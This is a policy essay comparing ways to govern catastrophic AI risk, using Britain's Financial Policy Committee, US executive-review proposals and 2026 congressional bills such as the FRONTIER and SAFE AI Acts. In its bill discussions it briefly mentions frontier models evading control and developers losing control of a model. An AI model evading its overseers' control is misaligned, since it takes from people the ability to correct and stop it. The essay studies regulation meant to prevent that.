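Britain's Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body set up after the 2008 crisis, has a legal duty to identify risks to the whole financial system and act to reduce them. Its members include the Bank's governor, the head of another financial regulator and several outside experts. The two main regulators must follow its recommendations or explain why they will not. The committee can also give them orders, but only on a short list of subjects, such as how much banks may borrow. Parliament must approve any addition to the list.

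In June 2014 the committee said that household debt was not an imminent threat, but it recommended limiting loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new mortgages, as insurance against a later surge in borrowing. It did not have to show that a crash would otherwise happen. Another of its 2014 recommendations made lenders test whether borrowers could cope with a rise of three percentage points in interest rates. The committee withdrew it in 2022, after a review found that the limit on large loans was enough.

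The committee publishes a record of its policy meetings and, twice a year, a report on financial stability. The Treasury writes to it every year about the government's priorities, and a committee of MPs questions its members. These checks did not prevent a serious failure in 2022. In 2018 the committee had examined whether pension funds and other investors could meet sudden demands for cash if interest rates rose by one percentage point. In September 2022 long-term rates on government debt rose by more than that within days, and the Bank had to buy £19.3 billion of the debt to stop a spiral of forced sales. Pension funds had a separate regulator, which the committee could advise but not command.

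A similar committee for AI could order tests or safeguards from a list that legislators had approved. Democratic control would be its weakest point. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should hand power to an independent body only if they can set it a goal clear enough to monitor. Banking crises happen often enough to give MPs some idea of how well the financial committee is doing. MPs would have much less evidence for judging an AI committee. Its decisions about who may use a powerful model would also be at least as political as decisions about who may have a mortgage.

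### Making agencies explain inaction

The White House has sometimes pressed agencies to do more. Livermore considers the Bush administration's prompt letters useful but not a great success, and thinks the request for trans-fat labels may have worked best. The letters were easy to dismiss as the personal views of OIRA's head at the time, and one of them asked agencies to reconsider several dozen existing rules that OIRA thought too costly. Under President Obama, OIRA had every agency look for outdated rules. They found several hundred possible changes that were expected to save billions of dollars.

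Livermore's proposed Catastrophic Risk Review would apply a more systematic approach to dangers that agencies neglect. The president would order the review, OIRA would lead it with an interagency group, and the public could comment. Reviewers would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, and could recommend new laws or research as well as regulations. After clearing the backlog of neglected risks, they would repeat the review regularly.

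Livermore warns that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money and staff. Livermore prefers cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle because it fits OIRA's usual role. But under that test, a risk with no accepted estimate could drop off the list again unless reviewers used break-even analysis.

Phillips-Robins would require each agency with a relevant risk to send OIRA an annual plan containing expert estimates of the risk's probability and size, the uncertainty around them, and proposals for reducing the risk. Public versions are meant to attract attention from Congress and the press. The plans could easily become routine paperwork, as Phillips-Robins says the existing planning duties have. Both proposals also depend on the White House, so a president who wanted less regulation could cancel them.

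Congress has already tried a version that a president cannot cancel. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in October 2024, covering AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been growing.

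This law requires officials to consider speculative harms but does little to make them act. It requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI. It also requires a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. British pandemic planners similarly prepared more to cope with deaths than to prevent them.

Accident investigation offers a stronger precedent. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot write rules, but when it makes a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt it and why. If Congress gave risk assessors the same right to a reply, an agency could still refuse to act on a frontier AI model, but it would have to publish a reason that legislators could challenge.

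### Judging how an agency works

Lerner and Tetlock's experiments support judging an agency on how it reaches its decisions, especially when the harm is so rare that results provide little evidence. An auditor could ask whether the agency looked for evidence against its own view, recorded dissent, considered milder measures and said in advance what would change its mind. If the danger never arrived, an official who had acted on a reasonable warning would then have a defence, which David Sencer lacked after the swine flu programme.

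The danger is box-ticking, as with Britain's missing SARS plan. Auditors can reduce it by asking to see the actual plans, running unannounced exercises and questioning junior staff, but this takes more skill than checking a form.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would check separately whether frontier AI developers follow their safety plans and whether those plans are good enough. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would have to hire an auditor every year to report whether they had followed their own plans. A developer could pass this audit by following a weak plan, although the government would set minimum requirements. Developers that had spent at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion would also need a licensed verifier to judge the plan itself at least every six months.

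The verifier's standard is flawed because it would treat a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, even if the developer had skipped a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would save $5 billion on average, but the standard wouldn't require it. Verifiers should also ask whether each further safeguard is worth its cost. Even then, a private firm would have to guess the probabilities.

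### Powers that expire

Graduated triggers let a regulator respond to weak evidence with a mild measure and save severe ones for stronger evidence. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and a quick test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 28 models, of which only 9 are dangerous, so banning them all would be a mistake. The regulator could instead delay the 28 for a month, give them a second, independent test of the same accuracy, and keep back only those that failed again. That would leave about 10 models, 8 of them dangerous, though the second test would clear another dangerous model by mistake.

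The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model in two stages. The secretary could first issue a provisional order stopping a developer from releasing, using or developing a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem before the secretary issued the order. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. Before then, the secretary could replace it with a final order backed by written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with new findings.

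Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. Judges could overturn a final order as arbitrary and capricious, but could not review a provisional one on those grounds unless a final order followed. A secretary could therefore stop a model for six weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

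The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a danger that exists today but might take years to cause harm could qualify. A company's lawyers would argue that "imminent" means the harm itself must be close. If judges agreed, the power would be of little use against a slow loss of control.

Expiry dates don't reliably end emergency powers. A 1976 US law ends each national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. The commerce secretary alone could keep renewing a final order, so Congress could require someone else's approval after the second or third renewal.

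Officials may also switch to a power without an expiry date. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave MPs a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers, but ministers imposed most lockdown rules under an older public health law that those votes did not cover. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Informal restrictions like those of June 2026 would then be unenforceable if officials based them on such a risk.

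Expiry can also end a useful protection by accident. In July 2023, a US programme requiring high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks lapsed because the Senate did not vote to extend it, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to do so. For rules on rare disasters, a compulsory review after a few years is safer than automatic repeal, because the rule stays in force if the legislature fails to act. Emergency orders against one company should instead end unless someone can justify them again.

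Officials would reconsider the bill's thresholds for coverage at least every two years but could only raise them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator would need a new law to cover them.

### Asking the public how much risk to accept

Experts can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to say how much of it other people should bear. The chairman of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that Britain's safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public could debate them. The regulator did so in 1988. It later settled on a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should normally have to tolerate from a large industrial hazard, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk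 until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Who takes part in a public consultation can affect its result. In 2003 the British government organised hundreds of meetings about genetically modified crops, and most of the people who came already opposed them. The organisers also recruited small groups of people who had not volunteered. These groups were more open to the crops at first, but became more cautious as they learned more.

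A panel chosen by lottery could discuss how much delay to a useful medicine people would accept for a lower risk of catastrophe, or who should bear the burden of proof. Views on these questions are harder to learn from a poll. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which voters wanted the next US president to support slowing AI down, but such a question does not establish what they would give up in return.

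A panel could choose a standard but could not tell a regulator whether an AI model met it. A risk limit of 1 in a million a year is useful for a reactor, whose risk engineers can estimate, but nobody can check whether a frontier AI model is below that limit. Panels should also remain advisory, because voters cannot remove their members.

### The bills before Congress

The main proposals differ most in who would test the models and who could stop them.

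| Proposal | Who would test or assess models | How the government could stop one | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed verifiers hired by developers | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Power to block dangerous models | New version from Representative Lori Trahan |
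| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Emergency orders; blocking a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refusing the approval needed for release | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers | Not yet decided | Principles without a bill |

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced H.R. 9925 with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, according to Hashim and colleagues.

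The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current bills with sponsors from both parties, and it would go furthest in acting on speculative harm. Hashim and colleagues report that a Commerce Department centre could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to keep meaningful control over AI research. It could do so without evidence that an automated laboratory had ever caused a disaster. Such a broad, lasting power needs stronger checks than a 45-day order does. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and describes the emergency power as being for "serious and immediate danger".

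Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The July FRONTIER Act would not have been much quicker. Officials would have had 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. Once the first verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have had another year to hire one.

Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set safety standards, with continuous testing, independent audits and compulsory incident reports. An aide said penalties were still to be negotiated, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework matters more than most outlines because Cantwell may chair the Senate Commerce Committee once Democrats take control in January.

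The July FRONTIER Act would improve on the reporting rules in the state laws in force. A developer would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill was weaker on inaction by the commerce secretary. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could do nothing. The bill did not expressly require a report to Congress on warnings the secretary had rejected, a duty that would cost almost nothing to add.

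State governments could also act if federal officials did not. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill set no end date for its ban on new state requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports, but it let state attorneys general sue under the federal law. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

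### Capture and mission creep

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Frontier AI makes this likely, because a few rich companies have most of the expertise and can hire the regulator's best staff. All three current bills also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A 2025 bill would put compulsory AI testing in the Energy Department instead, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Cantwell wants that department's national laboratories involved, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

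Companies can also shape the law before there is a regulator to capture. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own verifiers. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments whose sellers were paying them. The bill tries to prevent similar conflicts of interest by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent and to send their findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The GAO would also report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. But verifiers would be immune from almost all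 lawsuits over a catastrophe.

A better defence is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists led by Esther Duflo had pollution auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories they audited polluted less. Congress could set up a similar system for AI, funded by fees from developers. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside companies. They would not depend on developers for their pay, but they might grow too close to the companies, so the government should rotate them.

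Mission creep is a danger even if the regulator is independent. The July FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same as California's SB 53. Phillips-Robins reserves the word for threats that could kill tens of millions. The low threshold lets a regulator act early, but it could also lead officials to use powers meant for extreme dangers against fairly ordinary cyberattacks. The bill covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons or a model evading control, and applies its heaviest duties to the biggest developers. A co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, says in a statement from the Office of Congressman Obernolte that this focus on big developers spares smaller companies red tape. The same focus leaves the regulator dealing mainly with the few companies most able to capture it.

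### The designs against the test

The most promising combination is a permanent regulator with a duty to look for rare dangers, short-term powers to stop a model, and an outside body whose warnings the regulator must answer in public. Only the first two would let anyone act before harm occurs, and the outside body would make it harder for the regulator to do nothing.

| Design | Can it act before anyone counts the harm? | Who can check and correct it? | Who can end its power? | Main weakness |
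|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee, like Britain's | Yes, within powers that legislators list | Legislators and readers of its published records | Legislature | Dangers outside its powers; success is hard to see |
| Catastrophic Risk Review or annual agency plans | No, it can only press others to act | OIRA, Congress and the public | President | Agencies can ignore it |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | No | Congress | Congress | One assessment every ten years |
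| Judging agencies on process | Not by itself, but it protects officials who act on good reasons | Auditors | Legislature | Box-ticking |
| Emergency orders that expire | Yes | Courts, for final orders; Congress, through notices | They lapse unless the secretary renews them | Endless renewal; nobody can force the secretary to act |
| Approval before release | Yes | Courts, unless the law limits them | Congress | Capture, and delays to useful models |
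| Public panels on acceptable risk | No, they only advise on the standard | Legislators | Legislature | Nobody can measure whether a model meets the standard |
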